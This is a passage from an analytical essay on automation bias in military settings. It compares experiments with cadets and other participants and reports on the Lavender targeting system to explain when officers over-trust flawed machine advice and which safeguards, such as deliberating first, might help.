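
### Why the results differ

The West Point cadets and Holbrook's participants all identified a target, received advice that was often wrong and had a chance to change their answers. The biggest difference is that the cadets could check the advice in the easier rounds by looking at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown briefly.

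Officers in a headquarters may or may not be able to see the evidence they need to check a machine's advice. An analyst looking at a fresh photograph can see whether a box on the screen contains a missile launcher. The Israeli officers who said they approved Lavender's names after listening for a man's voice could not check whether the man was a militant. A low rate of automation bias among people who can see the evidence is a poor guide to how officers will behave when they can't.

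Time pressure explains less than one might expect, because extra time helps only if officers have something to check and think to check it. The cadets had seconds to identify each aircraft and were seldom misled, while the War College team worked from a bad plan for half an hour. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to make their final decisions, but by then the symbol was gone.

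It also matters whether people form their own view first. The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas the War College team asked the software for a plan straight away. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting AI, and that training exercises let them see the models fail. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Their participants answered first and still deferred, so these measures will probably work best where people also have evidence of their own.

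Cadets are convenient to study, but they may not respond to machine advice as commanders would. An experienced officer may notice an impossible plan at once, or may be so used to relying on a staff that they don't question another confident recommendation. Lushenko's survey is the only one of these studies to focus on senior officers, and it asked for their opinions rather than testing their behavior. Nobody has compared how colonels and lieutenants respond to the same flawed recommendation.

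In real operations, the prospect of killing civilians might make officers check the machine's advice more carefully. It might also make them defer more, because, as Sparrow argued, having ignored the machine is harder to explain than having followed it. Officers on a live staff also watch each other. A captain who doubts the software may speak up if a major does, or stay silent because everyone else seems satisfied. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, because their cadets worked alone.

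They also point out that an army can cause over-reliance through its own procedures. If a headquarters tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, someone who follows a bad recommendation may be obeying the procedure rather than showing bias. Abraham's sources described such an instruction for Lavender's lists. An experiment that leaves every participant free to refuse cannot measure how many would refuse under such an instruction.
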